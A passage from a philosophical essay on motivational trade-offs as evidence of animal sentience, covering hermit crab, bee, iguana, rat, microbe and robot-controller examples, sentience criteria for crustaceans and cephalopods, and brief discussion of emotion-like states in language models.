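Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and, except in extreme circumstances, don't abandon one unless another is available. In 2009, Elwood and Appel reported giving small electric shocks to crabs inside their shells. Some crabs had flat periwinkle shells, which they prefer, and others had top shells, which they like less. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood 2025) describes ten 8-volt shocks, each lasting a second, at 20-second intervals. Most crabs stayed in their shells. No unshocked crab left its shell, and more of the shocked crabs left top shells than periwinkle shells.

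The same researchers also raised the voltage step by step until the crabs came out. On average, crabs left top shells at 15.0 volts and periwinkle shells at 17.7 volts. The crabs first flinched at about the same voltage in both kinds of shell, which suggests that they felt, or at least detected, the same shock. The difference is therefore probably not due to periwinkle shells letting less current through.

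In a later experiment, only 41% of crabs in water that smelled of a predator left their shells before the voltage reached its limit of 25, compared with 80% of crabs that smelled a harmless animal and 95% of those in plain water. Among the crabs that left, the average voltage at which they did so was about the same in all three groups. That average omits every crab that would have left only above 25 volts, so it could be similar across the groups even if the predator's smell made crabs less willing to leave.

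Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) gave bumblebees a similar choice between heat and sugar in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*. Each bee could visit four feeders. Two of them, marked with one colour, always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, marked with another colour, held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the bee's group. At first all the feeders were at room temperature. Then the researchers heated the pads under the first two feeders to 55 °C, a temperature bees normally avoid.

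When all four feeders were equally sweet, the bees took half their meals from the first pair before it was heated and 30% afterwards. The weaker the solution in the cool feeders, the more often bees went to the hot ones. The bees also seemed to decide from memory. Early on, they made an average of 2.45 landings per trip without feeding, presumably to find out what a feeder offered, but by the last trip they made only 1.09.

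The statistics are in dispute. The main result is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the heat depended on how sweet the other feeders were. In *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda re-analysed the data and found no support for the original conclusion. One of their objections was that the interaction disappeared in a simpler model that assumes heat affects every bee equally.

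Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*, replied that individual bees differed greatly in how they responded to heat, and that a model that allows for this fits the data much better. In that model, the interaction has a P value of 0.033, or 0.037 with the nine bees they had originally excluded for not preferring the sweeter feeders. Read and Nityananda were not persuaded and responded with *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception in bees*. Gibbons's group has the stronger argument about individual differences, but a result that close to the usual threshold of 0.05 needs repeating with more bees.

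In an experiment by Balaskó and Cabanac (1998), iguanas had ordinary food under a heat lamp and lettuce, which they found more palatable, at the cold end of the enclosure. They left the warmth for the lettuce, but did so less often as the cold end got colder. Since they could have eaten under the lamp, a need for food doesn't explain the trips.

Balaskó and Cabanac also studied thirsty rats that had to cross a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. According to Brown and Birch, the rats drank a little more for each small rise in the tunnel's temperature or the drink's sweetness. In much older studies of electric shock and eating, one motive switched the other off at a certain level. The gradual change is better evidence that the rats weighed one motive against the other, and Cabanac took it to support his common-currency hypothesis.

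### The same pattern without a brain

Bacteria also behave as if they were weighing attractants against repellents. In 1974, Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent together, so that swimming toward one meant swimming toward the other. The cells followed whichever had the stronger effect at the concentrations used. Adler and Tso proposed that the cell adds up the opposing signals and passes the sum to its flagella. Researchers later discovered that receptors of different types all act on CheA, which explains how the cell could do this.

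A cell's condition can also alter what it gives up. Kalinin and colleagues (2010) put *E. coli* between two attractants, with serine increasing in one direction and a relative of aspartate in the other. The cells' direction depended on their ratio of the receptors Tar and Tsr, which changes as a culture grows denser. This choice was between two benefits, however, rather than between a benefit and a harm.

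Slime moulds make a choice more like the bees'. Bright light can harm *Physarum*, which normally keeps to the dark. When Latty and Beekman (2010) offered it equally good food in light and in shade, it tended to choose the shade, but it tended to choose the light when the food there was rich enough by comparison.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped them all. Brown and Birch describe experiments in which a harmful barrier of copper or fructose lay between worms and diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually signals food. Worms were more likely to cross if the smell was stronger, the barrier was weaker, or they hadn't eaten for a few hours.

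One or two pairs of neurons detect each of these stimuli, and another neuron in effect adds up their signals for going forward and for turning back. Some decisions involve only three neurons. Hunger appears to act by suppressing a feedback loop that strengthens the harm signal in well-fed worms.

Brown and Birch find no sign that the worm represents food rather than responding to a smell, though they don't conclude that it feels nothing. A defender of functional valence could give Artiga's reply here too, but a trade-off that three neurons can produce is also easy to build.

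### A controller that makes trade-offs

A robot could make trade-offs by following one rule:

approach if (hunger × food) − harm > 0

Here "food" is a sensor's estimate of how good the food is, "harm" is another sensor's estimate of the danger in reaching it, and "hunger" rises as the battery runs down. If the food is worth 0.6, the rule gives:

- hunger 1, harm 0.5: 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the robot approaches
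- hunger 1, harm 0.7: 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so it withdraws
- hunger 1.5, harm 0.7: 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so it approaches again

The most harm the robot will accept is hunger × food, which is 0.6 in the first two cases and 0.9 in the third. This limit rises smoothly with the quality of the food, much as a hermit crab's limit rises with the quality of its shell. The robot also passes the test for decisions in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, because its response to a given harm depends on its other needs.

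That test wrongly assumes that whatever isn't a reflex must be a decision. When two reflexes compete and the stronger one wins, the outcome depends on both stimuli. One could build the controller into Braitenberg's vehicle 2a by adding a heat sensor, a battery gauge and a few wires. If the original vehicle had no valence, it is hard to see why these parts would give it any.

### What robots show about pain

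The neuroscientist Shelley Adamo has used real robots to make a related argument. She brought robotics into the debate over insects in *Do insects feel pain?* (Adamo 2016) and developed the comparison in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (Adamo 2019). There she explains that researchers have inferred feelings in insects from behaviour that engineers can reproduce in machines. One robot, whose goals were to feed and survive, normally accepted poor food but accepted only good food when there were signs of an artificial predator. A robotic rat, programmed to register "discomfort" when wet, learned to find its way out of a water maze.

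Adamo draws two conclusions. The much safer one is that complex, motivated behaviour doesn't require feeling. Strictly, this assumes that the robots feel nothing, which nobody has proved. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* avoids the assumption by treating a function that a machine can also perform as evidence of information processing, but not as sufficient evidence of feeling. It adds that the function might still be necessary for consciousness in an animal.

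Her bolder conclusion is that insects probably feel no pain. Neurons use a lot of energy, and if feeling pain took even 100 extra neurons, a fruit fly's brain would use 0.1% more. If a fly can do everything it needs to without those neurons, natural selection should favour flies that lack them.

One reply is that the robot argument would also count against conscious suffering in birds and mammals, since robots can imitate them too. Adamo can answer that an extra neuron is proportionately about a million times greater a burden for a fly than for a person. A deeper problem is that her calculation treats feeling as an additional part. If pain is just certain kinds of processing, an animal that needs the processing will have the pain without anything being added. Natural selection also works with the nervous systems that animals already have, so an engineer's less burdensome design may never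 have been available.

The robots are a good reason not to infer feeling from a trade-off, but a weaker reason to deny that insects feel. The robots don't settle whether trade-offs are enough for functional valence. The robot with the artificial predator has a state that makes it more cautious about food, which is part of what fear does.

Experiments on people could help show whether trade-offs are evidence of feeling. Psychologists have compared conscious with unconscious vision to learn what people can see unconsciously. Brown and Birch are unsure whether anyone has made the same comparison for trade-offs, partly because it is hard to tell conscious from unconscious feelings. If people could weigh a harm against a benefit equally well without feeling either, trade-offs would be poor evidence of feeling in crabs.

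### Stricter versions of the requirement

A defender can answer the controller example by requiring a more demanding kind of trade-off, such as one between a harm and a benefit detected by different senses. The hermit crabs weighed a shock against a shell or a smell, the bees weighed heat against sugar, and the iguanas weighed cold against taste, so all three meet this requirement. But slime moulds also meet it, since they weigh light against nutrients, and the controller meets it trivially, because it can subtract one number from another regardless of which sensors produced them.

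Requiring a system to weigh stimuli from memory is more promising, because absent stimuli can't drive the response directly. Elwood observes that a hermit crab deciding whether to leave its shell is still getting shocks, so its trade-off doesn't meet this requirement. The shocks did have a lasting effect, since crabs were more ready to move into a new shell a day later. The iguanas may have remembered the lettuce, but they might also have seen or smelled it.

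Shore crabs are a stronger example of a trade-off. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, gave crabs a shock of 6 or 12 volts in a dark shelter and then put them back in the light. In later trials, the crabs chose whether to enter the shelter while the light was on but no shock was being delivered. Fewer entered if the earlier shock had been strong, and more entered if the light was bright.

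The bees come closest to weighing both sides from memory. In a follow-up test, Gibbons's group filled all the feeders with water and turned off the heat, so only the colours and positions could guide the bees. Their choices followed the same pattern as they had with real sugar and heat, with no significant difference. However, the test included only ten bees, too few to rule out a fairly large difference.

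The controller needs only four stored numbers to have this ability. Suppose it has learned that blue feeders have food 0.9 and harm 0.7, while yellow ones have food 0.3 and harm 0. At hunger 1, blue scores 0.2 and yellow 0.3, so the controller goes to yellow. At hunger 1.5, blue scores 0.65 and yellow 0.45, so it goes to blue. It is not sensing food or heat in either case. Requiring memory would therefore exclude *E. coli*, whose memory of its surroundings lasts a few seconds, but not a very small program.

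Another version requires a system to choose sensibly when it meets new combinations of harm and benefit. The rats provide the best evidence of this, because Balaskó and Cabanac could use their results to build a surface that predicts how much a rat will drink at a combination of temperature and sweetness it has not met. Brown and Birch also say that hermit crabs judge unfamiliar shells by their size, weight, fit and colour. The experiments on shocked crabs, heated feeders and iguanas did not test this ability.

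This requirement excludes one simple system, the hot-tile agent, which stores a separate number for each action and would have to learn about every new combination from scratch. The controller doesn't have to, because it can put any two numbers into its formula. Even if it has met food of 0.6 and harm of 0.7 only separately, it can work out that the food isn't worth the harm unless it is hungrier than usual.

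Gibbons's group argues that the interaction in the bees' choices rules out simple mechanisms of this sort. The interaction does rule out a mechanism that adds fixed values for sugar and heat, but a single multiplication can produce one. If a feeder's score were food × (1 − harm), a harm of 0.5 would lower the score by 0.3 for food worth 0.6 but by only 0.1 for food worth 0.2.

### Weighing a harm or turning it down

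The remaining version requires proof that the harm signal was not merely damped. A hungry animal might cross a painful barrier because it wants the food more, or because hunger has dulled the pain. In the second case, the animal could cross without comparing the food with the full harm.

Choices alone can't tell these apart. Dividing both sides of the controller's rule by hunger gives:

approach if food − (harm ÷ hunger) > 0

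This rule always produces the same behaviour as the other, but hunger weakens the harm instead of strengthening the food. At hunger 1.5, a harm of 0.7 counts as 0.47, which is less than the food's 0.6, so the robot approaches as before. To find out which rule a system follows, one has to measure another effect of the harm signal.

The voltage at which the hermit crabs first flinched is a measurement of this kind. It was the same in either shell, so a better shell apparently didn't make them less sensitive to the shock. This is good evidence but not proof, since the signal could be weakened somewhere between the flinch and the decision to leave. There is no comparable measurement for the bees and iguanas, but one could check whether bees on a hot feeder lift their feet less when the sugar is sweeter.

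| Experiment | Across senses | From memory | New combinations | Harm signal not damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit crabs, shock and shell | yes | no | not tested | partial evidence |
| Bumblebees, heat and sugar | yes | yes, in a small test | not tested | not tested |
| Iguanas, cold and lettuce | yes | unclear | not tested | not tested |
| Controller with stored values | yes | yes | yes | yes |

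The controller meets this version too, because its original rule leaves the harm at 0.7 while weighing it against the food. The worm fits less well, since hunger seems to work partly by damping its response to harm. But mammals also damp their responses to harm. Nerve cells that run down from a mammal's brain can reduce its response to injury, and Gibbons and colleagues suggest that this keeps pain from interfering with something more urgent, such as winning a fight for food. It would be unreasonable to deny that a dog has valence because its brain can reduce its pain.

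Damping may be one way that feelings settle a conflict. Brown and Birch describe a possible mechanism in which motives compete before the animal is conscious of them, and only the winning motive produces a feeling, which then drives what the animal does. Such an animal would feel either the pain or the attraction to the food, without comparing the two feelings.

### Pain that gets in the way of weighing

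Severe pain poses a further problem for the requirement, because it often makes people worse at weighing options. Brown and Birch cite experiments in which pain made people worse at telling high tones from low ones and at remembering which letter they had seen two letters earlier. People in pain also take more risks and give more weight to immediate rewards. Someone in agony may be unable to think about anything except making it stop.

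If every valenced state had to enter into a trade-off, the worst pains might fail to qualify. The requirement should therefore apply to what an animal can do in general, as with carry-over. Even then, a failure to make a trade-off is hard to interpret. Adamo reports that some insects go on feeding while another animal eats them. The injury may not count as bad for them, or food may outweigh it. A single observation can't decide between these explanations, but varying the food and the injury separately would help.

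Pain's hold on attention could also provide a better test. Brown and Birch suggest that if present pain holds attention more strongly than remembered pain, bees might need more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to choose it from memory. The controller would require the same amount in both cases unless an engineer gave it a second setting for harms it was currently sensing. The engineer could do this easily but would have to think of it, whereas bees that needed more sugar to stay would reveal something about how they weigh harms that the original experiment was not designed to find.

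## Combining the requirements

The controller weighs food against harm, but being harmed by one thing doesn't make it more likely to avoid others. *E. coli* combines many signals into one, but it doesn't learn from bad outcomes. Since each simple system seems to lack something, a defender of the approach–avoidance criterion could require flexibility, learning, central evaluation and trade-offs together.

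### Nine systems and four requirements

Each requirement has a weak and a strict sense:

- Flexibility. Weak: the response to a stimulus varies with the system's internal state. Strict: several different stimuli can cause a state that outlasts them and changes how readily the system approaches or avoids unrelated things.
- Learning. Weak: a good or bad outcome changes what the system does later. Strict: the system is capable of unlimited associative learning.
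- Central evaluation. Weak: many inputs feed one state that guides behaviour. Strict: choice, learning and attention all draw on that state.
- Trade-offs. Weak: the system accepts more harm for a larger benefit. Strict: it can weigh the two from memory, in combinations it has not met before.

Each cell in the table gives the weak sense first and the strict sense second. "Likely" means the evidence is indirect or comes from related animals.

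| System | Flexibility | Learning | Central evaluation | Trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a night setting | yes / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Braitenberg's vehicle 2a | no / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| *E. coli* (chemotaxis) | yes / no | no / no | yes / no | yes / no |
| Slime mould | yes / unknown | unknown / unknown | unknown / unknown | yes / unknown |
| Simple reward-learning agent | yes / no | yes / no | yes / partly | yes / no |
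| Box jellyfish | yes / unknown | yes / unknown | unknown / unknown | unknown / unknown |
| Bee | yes / likely | yes / likely | likely / unknown | disputed / unknown |
| Crab | yes / unknown | yes / unknown | likely / unknown | yes / unknown |
| Rat | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / likely |

The agent here is the hot-tile agent with food rewards added to its penalties. The crab row combines results from hermit crabs and shore crabs, which makes crabs look better studied than any one species is.

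Combining the weak senses helps, because it excludes the thermostat, the vehicle and *E. coli*, which meets three of them but fails on learning. Nobody has done the experiments needed to tell whether the slime mould meets all four, but the reward-learning agent does. The strict senses together exclude the agent, but among the four animals only the rat's row has no "unknown". Treating "unknown" as "no" would exclude bees and crabs because biologists have not yet run the experiments.

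### One short program

It takes very little to meet all four weak senses. Imagine a robot that visits coloured feeders. For each colour, its program stores an estimate of the food there, F, and of the harm, H, which adds together heat and knocks. The battery level runs from 0 to 1. The program repeats four steps:

1. Set hunger to 2 − battery level.
2. Give each colour a score of hunger × F − H.
3. Go to the colour with the highest score, or stay put if no score is above 0.
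4. After a visit, move F and H halfway to the values that the sensors measured.

Suppose the only feeder is blue, with food worth 0.6 and harm of 0.8, and the program starts with F at 0.5 and H at 0. If the battery stays full, hunger is 1 and the robot behaves as follows:

- The score is 0.5, so it visits. F becomes 0.55 and H becomes 0.4.
- The score is 0.15, so it visits again. F becomes 0.575 and H becomes 0.6.
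- The score is −0.025, so it stays away.

When the battery falls to half, hunger rises to 1.5. The score becomes 1.5 × 0.575 − 0.6, or about 0.26, and the robot goes back.

The robot's response to blue depends on its battery, and its bad visits changed what it did next. One score combines food, heat, knocks and hunger. The robot also trades harm against food. If the food had been worth 1 instead of 0.6, the score after two visits would have been 0.275, and the robot would have kept coming despite the same harm. Yet the claim that this robot finds the feeder unpleasant is no more plausible than the same claim about the earlier controller. Requiring all four abilities together only gives an engineer more to include.

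A few more lines of code would meet most of the strict senses too. An "alarm" variable like the one imagined for vehicle 2a could temporarily increase every H, which would give the robot carry-over. Only unlimited associative learning would need a much longer program, and it is also the requirement that would exclude people with amnesia.

If a species must meet every requirement, a mistake in any one of them can wrongly exclude it. Suppose that each of the four strict requirements wrongly excluded 10% of the species that have valence. If these mistakes were independent, requiring all four would exclude 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of those species. The total would be smaller if the same species tended to fail every test, but it would still be at least 10%.

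### Eight criteria for octopuses and crabs

Researchers who assess real animals therefore tend not to demand every feature. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew up eight criteria for the British government, which was deciding whether its animal-welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. In brief, the criteria ask whether an animal:

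1. has nociceptors, which are sensory cells that respond to damaging stimuli
2. has brain regions that combine information from different senses
3. has connections between its nociceptors and those regions
4. responds differently to injury after receiving a painkiller or local anaesthetic
5. makes motivational trade-offs between a harm and a benefit
6. protects itself flexibly, for instance by tending a wound
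7. learns by association, and not only by habituation or sensitisation
8. values a painkiller or anaesthetic when it is injured

Birch and colleagues first stated how confident they were that a group of animals meets each criterion. They then counted the criteria for which their confidence was high or very high. Seven or more amount to very strong evidence of sentience, five or six to strong evidence, and three or four to substantial evidence. The evidence was very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs. They had only medium confidence that octopuses make trade-offs, so a rule that required high confidence on all eight criteria would have excluded even octopuses.

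A low count does not mean that an animal failed the tests. In an update of the review, Schnell et al. report that nautiluses meet one of eight criteria, and they describe their sentience as unknown because so few people have studied them. Whenever a group did not satisfy a criterion, it was because positive evidence was lacking, not because they were confident that the group had failed.

The criteria easily exclude simple systems. The feeder robot would meet only the ones for trade-offs and associative learning, and *E. coli* at most the one for trade-offs. But the first three criteria concern the parts of a nervous system, so a bacterium or a robot cannot meet them however it behaves. Birch and colleagues had good reason to include them, because the government had asked about two groups of animals that all have nervous systems, and human pain depends on a nervous system. *Invertebrate sentience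 and sustainable seafood* explains that the framework covers both neural mechanisms that could generate sentience and behaviour that sentience would be likely to produce. Someone who used it against the liberality objection would need a further argument that only nervous systems can generate sentience, because the framework would exclude Martians without nervous systems as well as thermostats.

### What happened when researchers included bacteria

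Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works partly on animal welfare, looked for signs of sentience in organisms without nervous systems. Its *Invertebrate sentience table*, part of a project that ended in 2019, covers 53 features in 18 groups. Twelve groups are invertebrates, three are humans, cows and chickens, and the others are plants, prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells) and protists, a varied group that includes *Paramecium*. The researchers judged how likely each group was to have each feature, in four bands from "likely no" (0–25%) to "likely yes" (75–100%). Where they found no evidence, they entered "unknown".

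Rethink Priorities wanted to find out how common the features are among organisms that most people believe are not conscious. A feature that is common among plants is weak evidence that a crab feels pain. Some plants move away from harmful stimuli, as do all 12 invertebrate groups, so this feature would not help to distinguish an octopus from an earthworm. Rethink Priorities also mentions some evidence that plants learn by association, and suggests that anyone who accepts it might give such learning less weight in invertebrates.

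Members of the team later published their personal conclusions. In Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues' account, Daniela Waldhorn reports that plants, protists and prokaryotes have no nociceptors or anything equivalent. She found that they have some basic reactions, such as moving away from harm, but that these don't seem to vary with how strong the harm is or where it comes from. This understates what bacteria can do, since *E. coli* moves toward an attractant or away from a repellent depending on which has the stronger effect. Waldhorn concluded that all three groups are very probably not conscious, and Marcus Davis put the chance that they are conscious at approximately zero.

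Davis was most surprised by how widespread conditioned learning seemed to be. He found reports of it in nearly every group, including single-celled organisms, and even in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. He decided that these kinds of learning are unimpressive and largely ignored them when he considered the case for sentience in any animal, though one could instead take their prevalence as weak evidence that sentience is everywhere.

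The table also shows how much is unknown. Rethink Priorities' *Invertebrate sentience summary of findings part 1* reports no evidence either way in 43.6% of the invertebrate cases it examined. For motivational trade-offs the figure was 76.7%, the highest for any type of feature. Biologists have since tested bees and crabs further, but a strict requirement about trade-offs would still depend on the kind of evidence that is hardest to find.

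### How much detail a definition should include

Stricter requirements exclude the feeder robot, but they are also closer to a description of mammals. Shevlin (2021) names this difficulty in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*, pointing out that most scientific theories of consciousness are hard to apply beyond people because no animal or machine is likely to have exactly the same mental architecture. SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022) illustrates this with global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the mind share it. In humans, the workspace also works with planning, self-awareness and memories of past events. The theory doesn't settle whether a system that shares information without these abilities would be conscious.

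The same problem affects functional valence, as Williams notes, citing Henke (2026). "A state that makes a system seek some things and avoid others" describes the feeder robot. "A state that makes the face grimace, holds attention and brings back unhappy memories" describes people much better, but an insect's hard outer skeleton prevents it from grimacing even if it is in pain. Many definitions fall between these two, and it is hard to justify choosing one. The obvious way to learn which details matter is to study creatures whose valence nobody doubts, but those creatures resemble us in many ways that may not matter.

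Williams sorts the candidates into thin and thick criteria. The thin ones are the conditions that the strong form of the approach–avoidance criterion borrows, such as having a sign and a degree. They also require the state to respond to its triggers spontaneously, before anyone asks about it. The thick criteria are:

- Motivational role: the state motivates the system to get more or less of something. This includes acting on the experience itself, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache.
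- Common currency: the state helps the system compare unlike options.
- Mineness: the system has the state as its own, which is different from attributing it to someone else or acting it out.
- Cognitive bias: the state affects attention, memory, judgements about ambiguous things and sensitivity to losses.

Williams applies these criteria to three sets of experiments on language models, all of which found internal states that meet the thin criteria. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, identified patterns of activity for 171 emotions in one of Anthropic's models. The main dimension along which these patterns varied had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how positive each emotion is. But the same patterns were active whether the emotion belonged to the model's own character, the user or someone in a story, which gives no sign of mineness. Ren and colleagues came closest to testing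 the motivational role, by giving models a way to end a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations they would rate as less happy, though the strength of this link varied greatly between models. None of the experiments tested whether a model acts to change its own state, or whether the state biases its attention, memory or judgement. Williams concludes that the experiments neither establish functional valence in language models nor rule it out.

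The thick criteria separate simple systems from animals better than the thin ones do. The feeder robot's score has a sign and a degree, and it guides choices between different kinds of things, but the robot changes the score only by changing where it goes. An injured octopus that comes to prefer the chamber where an anaesthetic numbed its arm may be acting on its own state. Birch and colleagues' eighth criterion concerns the same kind of behaviour.

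Mineness is a more useful requirement for language models than for bacteria. *E. coli* cannot represent another cell's welfare, so it cannot mistake another cell's state for its own, but this hardly brings it closer to feeling anything. The thick criteria can also be too strict, since a sharp pain that didn't alter memory or judgement would still be a pain. Williams observes that researchers have found the cognitive biases mostly in moods and emotions, and that it is less clear whether brief pains and pleasures have them.

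### Letting the evidence add up

One option is to stop looking for a definition and treat each feature as evidence. No feature would then be necessary or sufficient, and other features could make up for a missing one. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* borrows this approach to pain from Lynne Sneddon and colleagues, who suggest that many pieces of evidence can together make a good case. Birch and colleagues' grades work similarly.

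Suppose, with invented numbers, that a species has a 10% chance of having valence before anyone examines it, and that each of four features is three times as common among species with valence as among those without. Finding one feature raises the chance to 25%. If the features are independent, finding all four multiplies the odds by 3⁴, or 81, and raises the chance to 90%. But if one mechanism produces all four, so that any species with one of them has the rest, the chance stays at 25% after finding the other three.

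Counting features is therefore not enough. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* gives more weight to findings that each rule out a different explanation than to several measures of the same response. An octopus that avoids the place where it was hurt might just be associating that place with danger. If it also seeks out a numbing drug, but only when injured, that association doesn't explain all of its behavior. Rethink Priorities, which uses a list of 53 features, likewise advises against judging a species by the percentage it has, because that percentage depends partly on which features the researchers chose.

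This approach also explains why the feeder robot is unconvincing. Among animals, trade-offs may be good evidence of valence because natural selection seldom produces them without many other features that accompany valence. An engineer can build the same trade-offs into a robot without those other features, so trade-offs are much weaker evidence in robots. A defender can say this without claiming that only living things have valence.

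The hardest objection is that setting the weights requires us to know already which species have valence. Otherwise we could not know that a feature is, say, three times as common among those species. Davis gave conditioned learning little weight because single cells seem capable of it and he was sure they are not sentient. Reber and Baluška, who believe that every cell feels, could accept the same experiments and draw the opposite conclusion. So we cannot use the method to settle whether bacteria have valence, because how we set the weights depends partly on the answer.

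Evidence from people can reduce this problem. If people can do something unconsciously, it is weaker evidence of feeling in animals, and Rethink Priorities' table has a column for whether people can do each thing unconsciously. Shevlin recommends what he calls a modest theoretical approach, in which researchers use evidence from animals to revise theories of consciousness, and use the theories to revise how they interpret that evidence. This is sensible, but it needs some fixed points. Dogs and thermostats can serve, though the hard cases are very different from both.

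### Letting the purpose set the detail

Williams suggests that the specificity problem may have no single solution, because different purposes call for different amounts of detail. An engineer who wants to know whether a language model will act as if it were panicking can use a loose definition, since safety depends mostly on behaviour. A biologist tracing how valence evolved might define it by the role it plays in several groups of animals and ignore features peculiar to mammals. For moral questions, Williams finds it plausible that a system's internal organisation matters as well as its behaviour, so the definition has to be more detailed.

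On this view, *E. coli* can count as having valence in a study of how cells steer and as lacking it in a discussion of animal welfare. These classifications need not contradict each other, just as a tomato can be a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. This view would also resolve much of the disagreement between Bliss-Moreau and her critics, provided that nobody carried a conclusion from one discussion into the other. For example, finding valence in bacteria under the biologist's definition would not be a reason to worry about their welfare.

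But we can choose a definition to suit our purposes only when nothing except usefulness depends on the choice. That is true of whether a tomato is a vegetable, but not of whether a crab suffers in boiling water. If suffering depends on the crab's internal organisation, some amount of detail is the right one whatever our reasons for asking. The liberality objection matters most for moral questions, and saying that these need a more detailed definition doesn't tell us which details to add. Someone who profits from boiling crabs could ask for more detail than any crab experiment has yet supplied, and the appeal to purposes would not show that they had asked for too much.
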